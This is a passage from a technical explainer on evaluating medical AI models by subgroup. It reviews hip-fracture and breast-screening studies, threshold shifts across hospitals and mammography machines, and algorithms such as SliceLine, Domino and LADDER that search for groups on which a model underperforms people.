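A review of the ten errors showed that several of the hips had abnormal bone, a group that nobody had listed. The cause was either Paget's disease, which disturbs bone renewal, or a badly deformed femoral head. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues relabelled all 400 images and found six such cases. The model had got three of them wrong, a 50% error rate compared with 2.5% overall.

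With three errors in six cases, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Three errors would still have been very surprising if someone had named this group beforehand. If ten errors were scattered at random over 400 cases, three or more would fall in a given group of six only about once in 4,600 tries. But the auditors chose the group after seeing the errors, so that figure overstates the evidence. The reported comparisons by group also don't include a radiologists' score for these six hips, and diseased bone can confuse people too.

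The model also missed a badly displaced fracture, a mistake a person would be unlikely to make because such fractures are normally among the easiest to see. Maps of which pixels influenced the model showed that it focused on the inner edge of the bone, where radiologists also look for a smooth arc called Shenton's line, and often ignored breaks in the outer edge. In the missed case, the displaced pieces may have lined up to look like an intact arc. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concede that little can be learned from one error, and such maps are known to be unreliable.

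The AUCs for both moderate and severe displacement round to 1.000 despite this miss, because a fracture can score higher than nearly every healthy hip and still fall below the threshold for calling a doctor. A comparison of AUCs by group should therefore also list the misses.

The researchers expected readers to object that the audit relies on one person's judgement and on tiny groups. They reply that these concerns are irrelevant because the audit is meant to find possible failures, not prove them. Liu and colleagues likewise say that a finding in a subgroup needs confirming in a large enough sample. For the hip model, they suggest watching for errors in deformed hips and not using it on those hips if the weakness is confirmed.

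This is a good defence of acting on suspicions, and confirming a failure this large would take few cases. If the model really gets half of abnormal hips wrong, it would almost certainly make three or more mistakes on 20 new ones, while a model with a 2.5% error rate would do so only about 1% of the time. At the rate seen in the test set, about 1,300 X-rays would include 20 abnormal hips. However, a similarly small sample can't show that the model is safe. The model and the radiologists had almost identical AUCs on fractures below the trochanters, but with only six such fractures, this isn't evidence that the model is safe there.

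### A screening study of 115,973 women

Breast screening allows much larger comparisons because British services keep old mammograms and each reader's decision. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers from Google and several British hospitals ran Google's system on mammograms of 115,973 women from five screening services. Most of the women had attended in 2015 or 2016. The researchers compared the AI's decisions with those of the first human reader, using a non-inferiority margin set in advance at 5 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity.

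The AI's sensitivity was 0.541 and the first reader's was 0.437. Both look low because the study counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months, including 336 that appeared between screening rounds and 789 found at the next round. Many of these may have been impossible to see at the time. A long follow-up is still the fairer test, because if only the cancers found at screening counted, the human readers would have determined which cancers were included, and the AI could get no credit for finding a tumour they had missed. Specificity was 0.943 for the AI and 0.952 for the first reader, a difference within the margin.

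A margin of 5 points is very loose for specificity. The first reader recalled 4.8% of healthy women, so the AI could have recalled up to 9.8%, about twice as many, and stayed within the margin. It recalled 5.7%, or about nine more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women than the first reader.

The AI recalled a smaller share of new patients than the first reader did but a larger share of returning patients, which the overall figures don't show. Among 16,104 women at their first screening, the AI recalled 7.1% and the first reader recalled 11.8%, and the AI found slightly more cancers. Among the 99,869 women who had been screened before, the published totals imply that the AI recalled about 6.4%, against 4.5% for the first reader, though it also found more cancers. A likely reason is that human readers can compare a new mammogram with the last one, while this system uses only the new one. A screening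 service could act on this difference because it could identify new patients before anyone reads their images.

The researchers then compared the AI with the first reader by age, ethnicity, breast density and local deprivation. They reported no notable differences, but the AI failed the non-inferiority test for sensitivity in two groups. Among women from the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods, its sensitivity was 7 points higher than the first reader's. It still failed the test because the group had too few cancers, which left a confidence interval from 10.3 points worse to 24.4 points better. Among women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 points lower, with an interval from 16.0 points worse to no difference. That group had 21 cancers, so the gap amounts to one cancer.

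In the terms used earlier, both groups are undetermined. The researchers note that neighbouring deprivation bands showed no similar pattern, which makes chance a likely explanation for the result in the deprived group. They say no statistical method could support a reliable conclusion about women of mixed ethnicity. The study therefore does not show that the AI is at least as good for every group, though it gives no good evidence that the AI is worse for any of them.

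Two design choices limit what the passing results show. The group comparisons were with one reader, but British women get two readers and often arbitration, so the AI could pass this test for a group and still leave those women worse off than under the existing service. The study also left out women with breast implants, women in high-risk programmes and most women under 67 who had no later screening visit to confirm that they were healthy. The researchers acknowledge that this last rule may have removed women whose circumstances keep them from attending regularly, a group that a fairness analysis should include.

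### How many cancers a group needs

The researchers estimate that an evaluator needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group for a confidence interval of plus or minus 5 points. That is far fewer than two separate samples would need, because the AI and the reader judge the same women. They both catch or both miss most cancers, and only their disagreements add uncertainty. The estimate is consistent with the two disagreeing on about 10% to 13% of cancers.

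The estimate that 150 to 200 cancers correspond to 10,000 to 15,000 mammograms per group looks too low. Screening found 876 cancers among the study's 115,973 women, or 7.6 per 1,000. At that rate, 150 to 200 cancers would take 20,000 to 26,000 mammograms. The estimate is about right only if cancers found after screening count too.

Even 200 cancers may be too few for a reliable test. If the AI and the reader are equally good in some group, the estimated difference is as likely to fall below zero as above it. With an interval of exactly 5 points either side, any estimate below zero fails the test, so an AI that deserves to pass would do so only half the time. Raising its chance to 80% takes about twice as many cancers, roughly 300 to 400. Fewer are needed when the AI's true lead is large, and its overall lead of 10 points probably explains why most groups passed despite their small size.

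*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the companion study of 50,000 women, had the same limitation. It divided the women into 29 groups by features such as age, ethnicity and type of X-ray machine, and 25 of the groups had fewer than 300 cancers. A human reader paired with AI was 5.7 percentage points less sensitive than two human readers on images from Siemens machines, a difference of two cancers out of 35. For women whose ethnicity wasn't recorded, the pair was 6.0 points less sensitive, a difference of five cancers out of 83.

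The Siemens result deserves more attention than its size suggests, because there is a reason to expect it. Only 0.9% of the images used to train the AI came from Siemens machines, which make up 16% of the machines in the British programme. In the larger study, one of the five services used only Siemens machines and had 396 cancers, and the AI's performance against the first reader held up there as it did at the other four. That comparison stopped before arbitration, so it doesn't settle whether the AI would do as well as a second human reader on Siemens images. But it makes a large weakness less likely, and suspicions raised by a small subgroup should be followed up in this way.

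### From the AI's reading to the final decision

The companion study also shows how a lead in one group can disappear once people act on the AI's advice. The 22 readers who arbitrated in it worked in pairs and saw the AI's marks on the images. The results below are for the cancers that screening had originally missed:

| Cancers that appeared later | Two humans, before arbitration | AI and human, before arbitration | Two humans, after | AI and human, after |
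|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between screening rounds | 15.4% | 32.4% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| At the next round | 12.8% | 34.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |

Before arbitration, the pair that included the AI had flagged at least twice as many of these cancers. Afterwards, the difference was about 3 points. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. They had some grounds for this, since the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women whose tumour had a recorded location. Arbitrators also see thousands of false alarms, and they correctly decided against recalling about three quarters of the healthy women the AI had flagged.

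A comparison of an AI with one reader can't predict the results of a service in which people make the final decision. After arbitration, overall sensitivity was 49.2% for the AI paired with a human and 48.0% for two humans.

The AI also gave no result for 8.7% of the women's mammograms, mostly because of implants, technical faults or an unusual number of images. Two people would still have to read those, so any claim that the AI can take over one of the two readings applies only to the other 91.3%.

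### Thresholds at new sites and on new machines

All these comparisons depend on the operating point, and one that suits one hospital can fail at another. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested their hip-fracture model on 81 X-rays from Stanford's medical centre in California. Its AUC was 0.980, not significantly lower than in Adelaide. But at the threshold chosen in Adelaide, a score of 0.62, the model's sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, so it missed ten of 40 fractures. The researchers judged that this drop would make the model unusable there.

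The model still ranked fractured hips above healthy ones, but it gave the Stanford images lower scores. The researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.0001 to bring sensitivity back above 95%, which reduced specificity from 100% to 87.8%. They chose that threshold after seeing the Stanford results, so it would need testing on new cases. A hospital that had read only the two AUCs would not have known that the threshold needed changing. No radiologists read the Stanford images for the study, so we don't know how the model compares with them there.

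In the British study, the scores moved the other way. The AI recalled 6.3% of women whose images came from an older machine, the Hologic Lorad Selenia, and 10.9% of those whose images came from the newer Hologic Selenia Dimensions. In the winter of 2023–24, the researchers ran the AI on 9,266 new mammograms at two London services, without affecting anyone's care. They had set its thresholds using data about eight years old. In the first weeks, it recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

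The researchers had planned for this and raised the thresholds, aiming for a recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. At one service the AI's rate fell to 6.7%, against 4.7% for the reader, which met the target. At the other it fell only to 10.0%, which was 5.3 points above the reader's rate, also 4.7%. As at Stanford, the AUC had barely changed.

Recall rates are available within days, but it takes years to learn which women had a cancer that everyone missed. Recall rates are therefore a practical guide for setting a threshold but a poor check on its safety, since they can't show how many more cancers a stricter threshold would miss. The two services together had 73 screen-detected cancers during the trial run. The researchers say two months of data was not enough to draw conclusions about any group.

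One threshold for a whole service can also hide a failure on one of its machines. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three kinds of machine. They first set the threshold that worked best across all three, then the best one for each machine. The table gives sensitivity and specificity, with the programme's usual double reading for comparison:

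| Machine | Cancers | Double reading | AI, shared threshold | AI, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 83.8% / 97.6% | 90.5% / 76.9% | 87.8% / 87.6% |
| GE | 21 | 95.2% / 97.6% | 90.5% / 77.6% | 90.5% / 83.1% |
| Philips | 35 | 94.3% / 96.9% | 65.7% / 95.4% | 77.1% / 92.0% |

With the shared threshold, the AI caught 90.5% of cancers on two of the machines and 65.7% on the Philips one. Its typical score for a Philips image was 3 out of 100, compared with 8 and 10 for the others. Giving the Philips machine a lower threshold recovered some of the cancers, but the AI still had lower sensitivity and specificity than the radiologists. Radiologists did well on the Philips images, so the images weren't the problem. The manufacturer said most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

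With only 35 cancers, the intervals are wide, but they barely touch: 48% to 81% for the AI and 81% to 99% for the radiologists. Blum and colleagues chose each threshold on the same cancers they used to score it, which inflates the AI's results. They conclude that services need a separate threshold for each machine and may have to stop using an AI on some machines. The study doesn't show that the AI beats radiologists on the Siemens images either. The AI caught more of the cancers there, but it flagged about 23% of healthy women at the shared threshold and 12% at the Siemens threshold, while double reading with a consensus conference recalled about 2%.

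### What randomised trials report by group

To learn how radiologists behave when an AI's advice affects real patients, which old images can't show, researchers need a trial that randomly assigns women to screening with or without AI. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of this kind, the AI sorted mammograms by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's sensitivity results by age, breast density and type of cancer, as planned from the start.

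They found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities. In extremely dense breasts, where tumours are hardest to see, Diagnostic Imaging reports sensitivities of 71.1% with AI and 60% without. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue. Allegretto reports in-situ sensitivities of 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. That 1.1-point gap could easily be chance, and sensitivity was high in both arms.

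MASAI was even less suited than the British studies to comparisons within groups. Lund University, which ran the trial, counts 82 interval cancers in the AI arm and 93 in the other. Combined with the published sensitivities, these numbers imply about 420 cancers in the AI arm and 355 in the other. Each arm had different women, so the trial can't compare two readings of the same image. When sensitivity is around 80%, a trial with this design needs about 490 cancers in each arm to estimate a difference in sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, which is more than MASAI had even before dividing its cases by age or breast density.

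The trial's main result was also close to its limit, which allowed the interval cancer rate to be up to 20% higher with AI than without it. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% higher. Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) notes that the trial wasn't large enough to formally compare the kinds of interval cancer in the two arms. The consistent pattern across groups is encouraging, but it can't establish non-inferiority in each group. Because radiologists made every decision, none of these figures measures the AI alone.

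A much larger British trial, called EDITH, has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) reports that the trial will run at 30 sites and test whether AI can replace one of the two people who read each mammogram.

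EDITH should settle questions about large groups, such as age bands, that earlier studies had to leave open, but it may still be too small for the two groups that failed in the British study. If all 700,000 women take part and resemble the women in that study, about 6,800 will be of mixed ethnicity, and screening will find roughly 50 cancers among them. It will find about 100 among women from the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods. Both numbers are below the 150 to 200 cancers that the researchers recommend, even for comparing two readings of the same images. An evaluator can't wait for ordinary screening to produce enough cases in groups this small. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* recommends that tests by ethnicity add enriched datasets, with extra cancer cases deliberately collected from the groups that have too few, to the representative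 ones.

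## How slice discovery algorithms search for weak groups

Collecting extra cases helps only with groups that somebody has already identified. The hip-fracture auditors identified abnormal bone as a group only by looking through the model's ten errors, and looking through thousands of errors takes too long. A *slice discovery method* is an algorithm that searches a model's results on a test set and returns coherent groups of cases on which the model does badly.

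### The problem in symbols

Let ℓ(x) be the model's *loss* on case x, a number that is higher for worse answers. In the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A candidate slice is a rule g, with g(x) = 1 for the cases inside the slice and 0 for the rest. By the usual definition, as given by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, a slice is weak if

E[ℓ(x) | g(x) = 1] − E[ℓ(x)] > τ.

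A slice is weak when the model's average loss inside it exceeds the average over all cases by more than τ, a threshold fixed in advance. If a model gets 5% of all cases wrong and τ is 10 points, a slice is weak when the model gets more than 15% of it wrong. The rule that defines any slice has to describe something people can recognise.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares a slice with the remaining cases instead of with the whole set. If a slice makes up a share w of the cases, its gap from the overall average is (1 − w) times its gap from the rest, so the choice matters most for large slices. For example, if a set has equal numbers of women and men, and a model is wrong for 20% of the women and 10% of the men, its error rate for women is 10 points higher than for men but only 5 points higher than the average.

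### Searching for cases where people do better

A search on the model's loss finds cases that are hard for the model, and many of them will be hard for people too. To find groups where people would do better, an evaluator can replace the model's loss with the difference between the two losses on the same case:

d(x) = model's loss on x − human's loss on x.

With right-or-wrong answers, d is the score of +1, −1 or 0 suggested earlier for audits. The evaluator should also change the threshold, and look for slices where the average of d is above zero, or above the non-inferiority margin, whatever the overall average is. If a model leads people by 5 points overall and by 1 point in some slice, that slice is 4 points below average but gives no reason to prefer people.

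Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, suggest subtracting an old model's loss from a new model's to check whether the new one would perform worse on any slice. To compare an AI system with people, human loss would replace the old model's loss. Chung and colleagues mention comparing two models only as an extension, and develop their method for a single model.

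The search needs human answers for every case because nobody knows in advance which cases will be in the slices that matter. If radiologists have read 300 randomly chosen images from a test set of 10,000, a slice of 100 images will contain about three with a human answer, and the average of d in that slice will be almost pure noise.

None of the methods below takes human answers as an input. Part of the reason is probably that clinicians in a reader study manage a few hundred images, while these algorithms often need thousands. The developers who use them also mostly want to know what to fix in a model, which doesn't depend on how people would have done. Public datasets usually supply a correct label but no independent human answer. If the label is one doctor's opinion, scoring that doctor against it gives a loss of zero on every case. Archives like those behind the British screening studies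 avoid this problem.

### Searching combinations of attributes

The search is simplest when every case comes with recorded attributes, such as age, sex and occupation. Slice Finder, the program that Chung and colleagues built, tries short descriptions before long ones. It sorts numbers such as age into ranges, then takes each slice with a single condition, such as "male", and computes an *effect size*:

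effect size = √2 × (average loss in the slice − average loss outside it) / √(variance in the slice + variance outside it).

An effect size of 1 means the two averages are about one standard deviation apart. Slice Finder reports a slice if it reaches the chosen effect size and a significance test shows that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The program then adds a second condition to the slices that didn't qualify, then a third, until it has found as many weak slices as the user asked for. It also limits the share of false alarms during the search.

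Chung and colleagues tested a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Its average log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability, was 0.35 overall, 0.41 for men and 0.56 for the roughly 400 people with doctorates. Slice Finder can also search with a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the cases in two. A tree is easy to read, but its slices can't overlap, so it would have trouble reporting both "male" and "doctorate".

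Slice Finder never subdivides a slice that it has already reported. This keeps its descriptions short, but if "male" qualifies, the program won't go on to examine men with doctorates, who may be much worse off. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that this rule can hide the most interesting slices. Their program ranks slices by a score instead:

score = α × (slice's average loss / overall average loss − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / slice size − 1),

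where n is the total number of cases. The first part rewards a high loss and the second penalises a small slice. The weight α sets the balance, and it has to be above 0.5. Even a slice that contained every error would score only (2α − 1) × (n / slice size − 1), which isn't positive for any smaller α. Sagadeeva and Boehm used 0.95 in most of their experiments, though their published algorithm lists 0.5 as the default.

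The number of possible slices grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so SliceLine has to skip most of them. It can do so safely because adding a condition to a slice never adds cases or errors. Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases and 100 errors. For a set of this size, SliceLine usually ignores slices with fewer than 32 cases. If it finds a slice of 60 cases with three errors, any narrower slice within it that meets the minimum has at most three errors in at least 32 cases, so its error rate is at most 9.4%. That is below the overall rate of 10%, so SliceLine can discard all the narrower slices without evaluating them. It also discards slices that can't beat the best ones found so far.

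This *pruning* never removes a slice that could be among the highest-scoring, so SliceLine always finds the highest-scoring slices, which Slice Finder doesn't guarantee. But some datasets had so many correlated attributes that Sagadeeva and Boehm had to limit slice descriptions to three or four conditions.

### A worked example with twelve mammograms

Suppose twelve women have breast cancer. Six have dense breasts, and six had their mammograms on a new machine, with three women in each combination. A model misses five of the cancers and a radiologist misses six, so the model is slightly better overall. Breast density and machine have two values each, which gives eight candidate slices, four defined by one attribute and four by both.

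SliceLine can score the model's misses directly, but not d, because it requires losses of zero or more and divides by their average. Adding 1 to every value of d solves both problems here. The table uses α = 0.95 and a minimum size of three cases:

| Slice | Cases | Model's misses | Radiologist's misses | Score on model's loss | Average d | Score on d + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6 | 4 | 4 | **0.52** | 0 | 0.04 |
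| Not dense | 6 | 1 | 2 | −0.62 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| Old machine | 6 | 2 | 5 | −0.24 | −0.50 | −0.48 |
| New machine | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.14 | +0.33 | **0.38** |
| Dense, old machine | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.42 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Dense, new machine | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | +0.33 | 0.28 |
| Not dense, old machine | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1.10 | −0.67 | −0.75 |
| Not dense, new machine | 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.34 | +0.33 | 0.28 |

When the slices are ranked by the model's loss, dense breasts come first. The model misses four of those six cancers, 1.6 times its overall miss rate, so the slice scores 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.52. The new machine comes fourth. It comes first when the slices are ranked by d, because the model misses three cancers there and the radiologist misses one. The two narrower slices with the new machine have the same average d but score lower because they are half the size.

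The two winning groups lead to different decisions. If the clinic sends women with dense breasts to the radiologist and leaves the rest to the model, the radiologist and model together miss five cancers, no fewer than the model alone. These women are the large group on which the model does worst, but the radiologist finds their scans just as hard. If the clinic instead sends women scanned on the new machine to the radiologist, the radiologist and model miss three.

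Dense breasts still score slightly above zero in the last column, although the model is no worse than the radiologist there. This happens because SliceLine compares each slice with the overall average, and the model is ahead overall. An evaluator should therefore use the score to rank slices and check the sign of the average d separately. Adding 1 also shrinks the relative differences between slices, which gives size more influence, so the evaluator may need to choose α again. With real data, twelve cases would be far too few to act on, since one different answer from the radiologist on the new machine would halve the model's deficit there.

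### Images without recorded attributes

Photographs and scans rarely come with columns to search, so one approach is to create them. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) start with a list of attributes that safety experts consider important, such as a pedestrian's age or how much of the person is hidden. They use CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, to tag every image with these attributes, then run SliceLine on the tags.

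CLIP's mistakes make weak slices look milder than they are, because they mix cases from outside the slice into it. Suppose that 80% of the pedestrians tagged "hidden" really are hidden, and 90% of those tagged "visible" really are visible. A detector misses 30% of the first group and 12% of the second. Gannamaneni and colleagues' correction gives

(0.30 × 0.9 − 0.12 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 35%

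as the miss rate for people who really are hidden. The formula assumes that the detector does equally well on hidden people whether CLIP tagged them correctly or not. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this doesn't always hold. A dark, blurred image, for instance, could easily confuse both systems.

Tagging finds only weaknesses along the dimensions that someone listed. The alternative is to search a network's *representation* of each image, the list of numbers that the chest-drain researchers clustered with k-means. GEORGE, a method that Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, introduced, develops the same idea in several steps:

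1. It trains a network on the ordinary labels, such as "benign" and "malignant", and records the representation of every image.
2. It compresses each representation to a few numbers while keeping similar images close together.
3. It clusters the images within each label separately, choosing the number of clusters automatically.
4. It then splits the clusters further to recover small groups and discards the splits that look spurious.

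GEORGE includes the fourth step because k-means and similar methods often missed small clusters, which were frequently the rare groups on which the model did worst. It then retrains the network to do as well as possible on its worst cluster, but an evaluator can stop before retraining and measure the error rate in each cluster.

Sohoni and colleagues also explain why weak groups should show up in a model's representation. The network's answer depends only on this representation. If two groups had the same distribution of representations, the network would make errors equally often on both. So if it does worse on one group, their representations must differ, and the larger the gap in accuracy, the easier the groups are to separate.

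This argument doesn't apply to comparisons with people. Suppose a model misses 10% of two kinds of tumour, while radiologists miss 10% of the first and 2% of the second. The model is far behind on the second kind, but because its own error rates are equal, its representation need not separate the two. GEORGE could put both in one cluster, and the cluster's average would understate the deficit. An evaluator looking for groups where people do better should probably also use a representation from another network.

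### Spotlight

GEORGE divides up the whole test set, though most clusters won't be of interest. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search directly for one region of the representation where losses are high. Each case i has a representation xᵢ and gets a weight that falls with its distance from a centre μ:

kᵢ = max(1 − b × (distance from xᵢ to μ)², 0).

A larger b makes the spotlight narrower. The algorithm adjusts μ and b to maximize the weighted average loss, Σkᵢℓᵢ / Σkᵢ, while keeping the total weight Σkᵢ above a minimum. Without the minimum, the spotlight would shrink onto the single worst case. The spotlight starts wide enough to cover every case and gradually narrows. To find a second region, the algorithm reduces the losses of the cases in the first and starts again.

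The minimum size of a spotlight is a matter of judgement. d'Eon and colleagues tried values from 0.1% to 10% of the data and found that small spotlights had no visible theme and large ones were too broad. They settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data.

Spotlight can find different problems from those found by reading the worst errors. In a test on Amazon reviews, a model trained only on English had to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The reviews with the highest losses were nearly all mislabelled, such as a complaint about a waste of money that carried four or five stars. The first spotlight contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently called negative. Spotlight can also group examples with different labels, which GEORGE can't do because it clusters each label separately.

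The weighted average works equally well with d in place of the loss, since it doesn't require positive numbers. However, Spotlight searches the model's last layer, so, like GEORGE, it can miss weak groups when people are better than the model at telling two groups apart. Neither method describes what it finds, so someone has to look through the images and guess what they have in common.

### Domino

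Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, can also write a description of each group it finds. It first *embeds* each case, turning it into a list of numbers, using a network trained on images paired with text. One such network, CLIP, learned from 400 million pairs to give an image and its caption similar lists, so a photograph of a racing car gets a list close to the one for the words "racing car". General-purpose embeddings are likely to be poor for specialised images, so for chest X-rays Eyuboglu and colleagues trained their own network on X-rays and radiologists' reports.

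The second step groups the cases. Domino uses a *mixture model*, which assumes that the data come from several hidden groups and estimates what each is like. For case i, let zᵢ be the embedding, yᵢ the correct label and ŷᵢ the model's prediction. Domino chooses its groups S₁, S₂ and so on to maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ.

P(Sⱼ) is the share of cases in group j. The next three factors measure how typical the case's content, label and prediction are for that group. Within a group, content follows a bell curve around the group's centre, and the label and the prediction each have their own frequencies. A group fits well if its images look alike, have the same correct answer and get the same answer from the model. One such group would be chest X-rays that show a pneumothorax but no drain and that the model calls healthy.

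The algorithm starts with groups that each contain mostly one type of outcome, such as missed cases or false alarms, because starting from clusters of similar images had produced groups that mixed errors with correct answers. It then estimates how likely each case is to belong to each group, recalculates the groups from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing much.

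The weight γ sets how much the label and prediction count compared with content. At γ = 0 they have no effect, and Domino becomes ordinary clustering by appearance. Suppose an image fits group A's content eight times as well as group B's, but the model's prediction for it has a probability of 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B, with everything else equal. At γ = 1, the odds that the image belongs to A rather than B are 8 × (0.2/0.8), or 2 to 1 in favour of A. At γ = 10, they are 8 × (0.2/0.8)¹⁰, or about 130,000 to 1 in favour of B.

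Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10. A value this high is reasonable because embeddings can have more than a hundred dimensions, so differences in content can easily outweigh two single answers. They advise lowering γ if the groups look incoherent and raising it if the model does well on them.

Cases that the model gets right can also fit together, so a group that fits well isn't necessarily weak. Domino therefore builds 25 groups and keeps those in which the frequencies of the correct labels and of the predictions differ most. If 90% of a group has the disease and the model predicts it for 20%, the model is wrong on at least 70% of the group. But this check can miss a weak group. If half the patients in a group are ill, and the model labels every ill patient healthy and every healthy one ill, both frequencies are 50% and the difference is zero. A high γ makes such mixed groups less likely.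 An evaluator can also compute each group's error rate.

The third step describes each group. Domino averages the embeddings of the group's cases and subtracts the average for their most common label, so that a group of cars isn't just described as "car". It then picks the closest match from thousands of candidate phrases. In a demonstration from Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, a widely used image classifier struggled with racing cars and with photographs taken inside cars. A sports broadcaster would care a great deal about the first weakness, but a developer of self-driving cars might not mind the second.

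Domino needs only a model's predictions, not its internals, so a hospital could run it on a commercial product. It doesn't use human answers, but an evaluator could add them as a fourth factor, P(hᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ, where hᵢ is the person's answer, and rank the groups by the model's error rate minus the person's. The groups would then tend to separate cases that only the model got wrong from cases that both got wrong. In its developers' tests, the original version recovered 36% of the weak slices they had planted.

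### Language models that propose explanations

Domino finds a group first and describes it afterwards, so the description may fit only some of its members. Some newer methods propose an explanation first and then check it.

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) starts with the average difference between the cases that a classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. It maps this difference into a joint image-text space like CLIP's and retrieves the closest sentences from radiology reports or image captions. For a pneumothorax classifier, many of the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the sentences, proposes what the classifier might be relying on, and writes several new sentences to test each idea. LADDER then measures how closely each image matches the test sentences. The poorly matching images form a weak slice if the classifier's error rate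 on them is at least 10% above its rate for the whole class. In the pneumothorax example, the weak slice was pneumothoraces without a chest tube.

The language model takes only text as input, and Ghosh and colleagues put its total cost at about $28. It can also use patient records and the technical data stored with a scan, which might reveal a weakness that isn't visible in the image. But if no report mentions a feature, the retrieved sentences won't either. An evaluator could look for places where people do better by comparing the cases that only the model being tested got right with those that only people got right, without changing the other steps.

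GH-ESD, which Zhang and colleagues at Apple published in December 2025, is designed for models that locate objects in a scene, where one image can contain several successes and failures. A language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", drawing on general knowledge and captions of the test images. A second model, which takes images as input, then judges whether each object meets the condition. GH-ESD scores each object from 0 to 1 by how strongly this model favours "yes" over "no".

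Zhang and colleagues check whether errors become more common as an object's score for a condition rises, rather than comparing objects that meet the condition with those that don't. They reason that a real cause of failure should cause more errors when it is more clearly present. The program takes the objects with scores above 0.5, sorts them, and fits a straight line within each of many overlapping windows. It keeps the condition if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. Looking for a trend makes the result less sensitive to the cutoff between "night" and "not night". But a window can contain as few as five objects, and the steepest of many short lines will often be steep by chance. Zhang and colleagues also tested a rank correlation with a significance requirement, which looks safer.

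### Slices built from a model's own concepts

LADDER and GH-ESD use other models to explain a model's errors, so an explanation can sound right without matching what went wrong inside the model being tested. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, May 2026) avoids this by working with *concept bottleneck models*. Such a model first estimates whether certain named concepts are present, such as "asymmetry" in a skin lesion, and then makes its diagnosis from those estimates alone.

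If the diagnosis depends only on the concepts, an evaluator can change one and see how the diagnosis changes. CB-SLICE does this for every case the model got wrong, switching each concept on or off and recording how far the diagnosis moves. It keeps the concepts with the largest effects and clusters the errors by the model's confidence in each of them. It also favors clusters whose members share both the true concepts and the model's estimates of them. For example, a cluster might contain asymmetric lesions that the model labeled symmetric. CB-SLICE names each cluster after the concepts that most determine membership, and ranks large, compact clusters with consistent wrong answers first.

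CB-SLICE works only on models with this design, and someone has to supply concept labels for the test cases. It also clusters only the errors so, as with error auditing by hand, an evaluator would need to find every test case with the same concepts and compute their error rate before calling a cluster a weak slice.

### Choosing what to retest after an update

A slice can become weak when a developer changes the model or its instructions, even if the average improves. Rerunning every test after each change is expensive when the system is an AI agent that takes many steps per task. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, August 2026) tries to work out from a few reruns which slices have probably got worse.

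CASPER was tested on an agent that fixes software bugs, using 500 bugs from a standard benchmark. From the logs of the agent's old version, it computes ten measures of how the agent worked on each bug, such as the share of steps spent testing the fix. An evolutionary algorithm then divides the bugs into small slices, starting with random divisions and repeatedly keeping, combining and altering the better ones. In a good division, the agent either solves most of the bugs in a slice or fails most of them, and its behaviour is similar within each slice and different between slices, so a few bugs can represent the rest of their slice.

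After an update, CASPER runs the new version on those few bugs. It ranks the slices by whether failures seem to have increased and by how much the agent's behaviour has shifted. Developers then rerun the top-ranked slices in full.

One update replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model from the same family. The share of bugs solved rose from 71.4% to 76.8%, but the agent did worse in 7 of 52 slices. Some of those seven declines are probably chance, because there are only about ten bugs per slice and one additional failure counts as worse. CASPER's slices are also unsuitable for routing, because they depend on how the agent behaved, which is known only after it has attempted the task.

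In a comparison with people, updating the model changes only the model's half of d. An evaluator can reuse the human answers, which cost the most to collect, as long as the cases and the standard of human work stay the same. The slices to rerun first are those where the old model was only slightly ahead of people, because a small loss there would put the new one behind.

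## Experiments on whether discovered slices can be trusted

A slice discovery method will usually return some groups even if the model has no real weak spots. It is hard to tell how often those groups are real weak spots, because nobody has a complete list of a model's weaknesses to check them against.

### Failures planted on purpose

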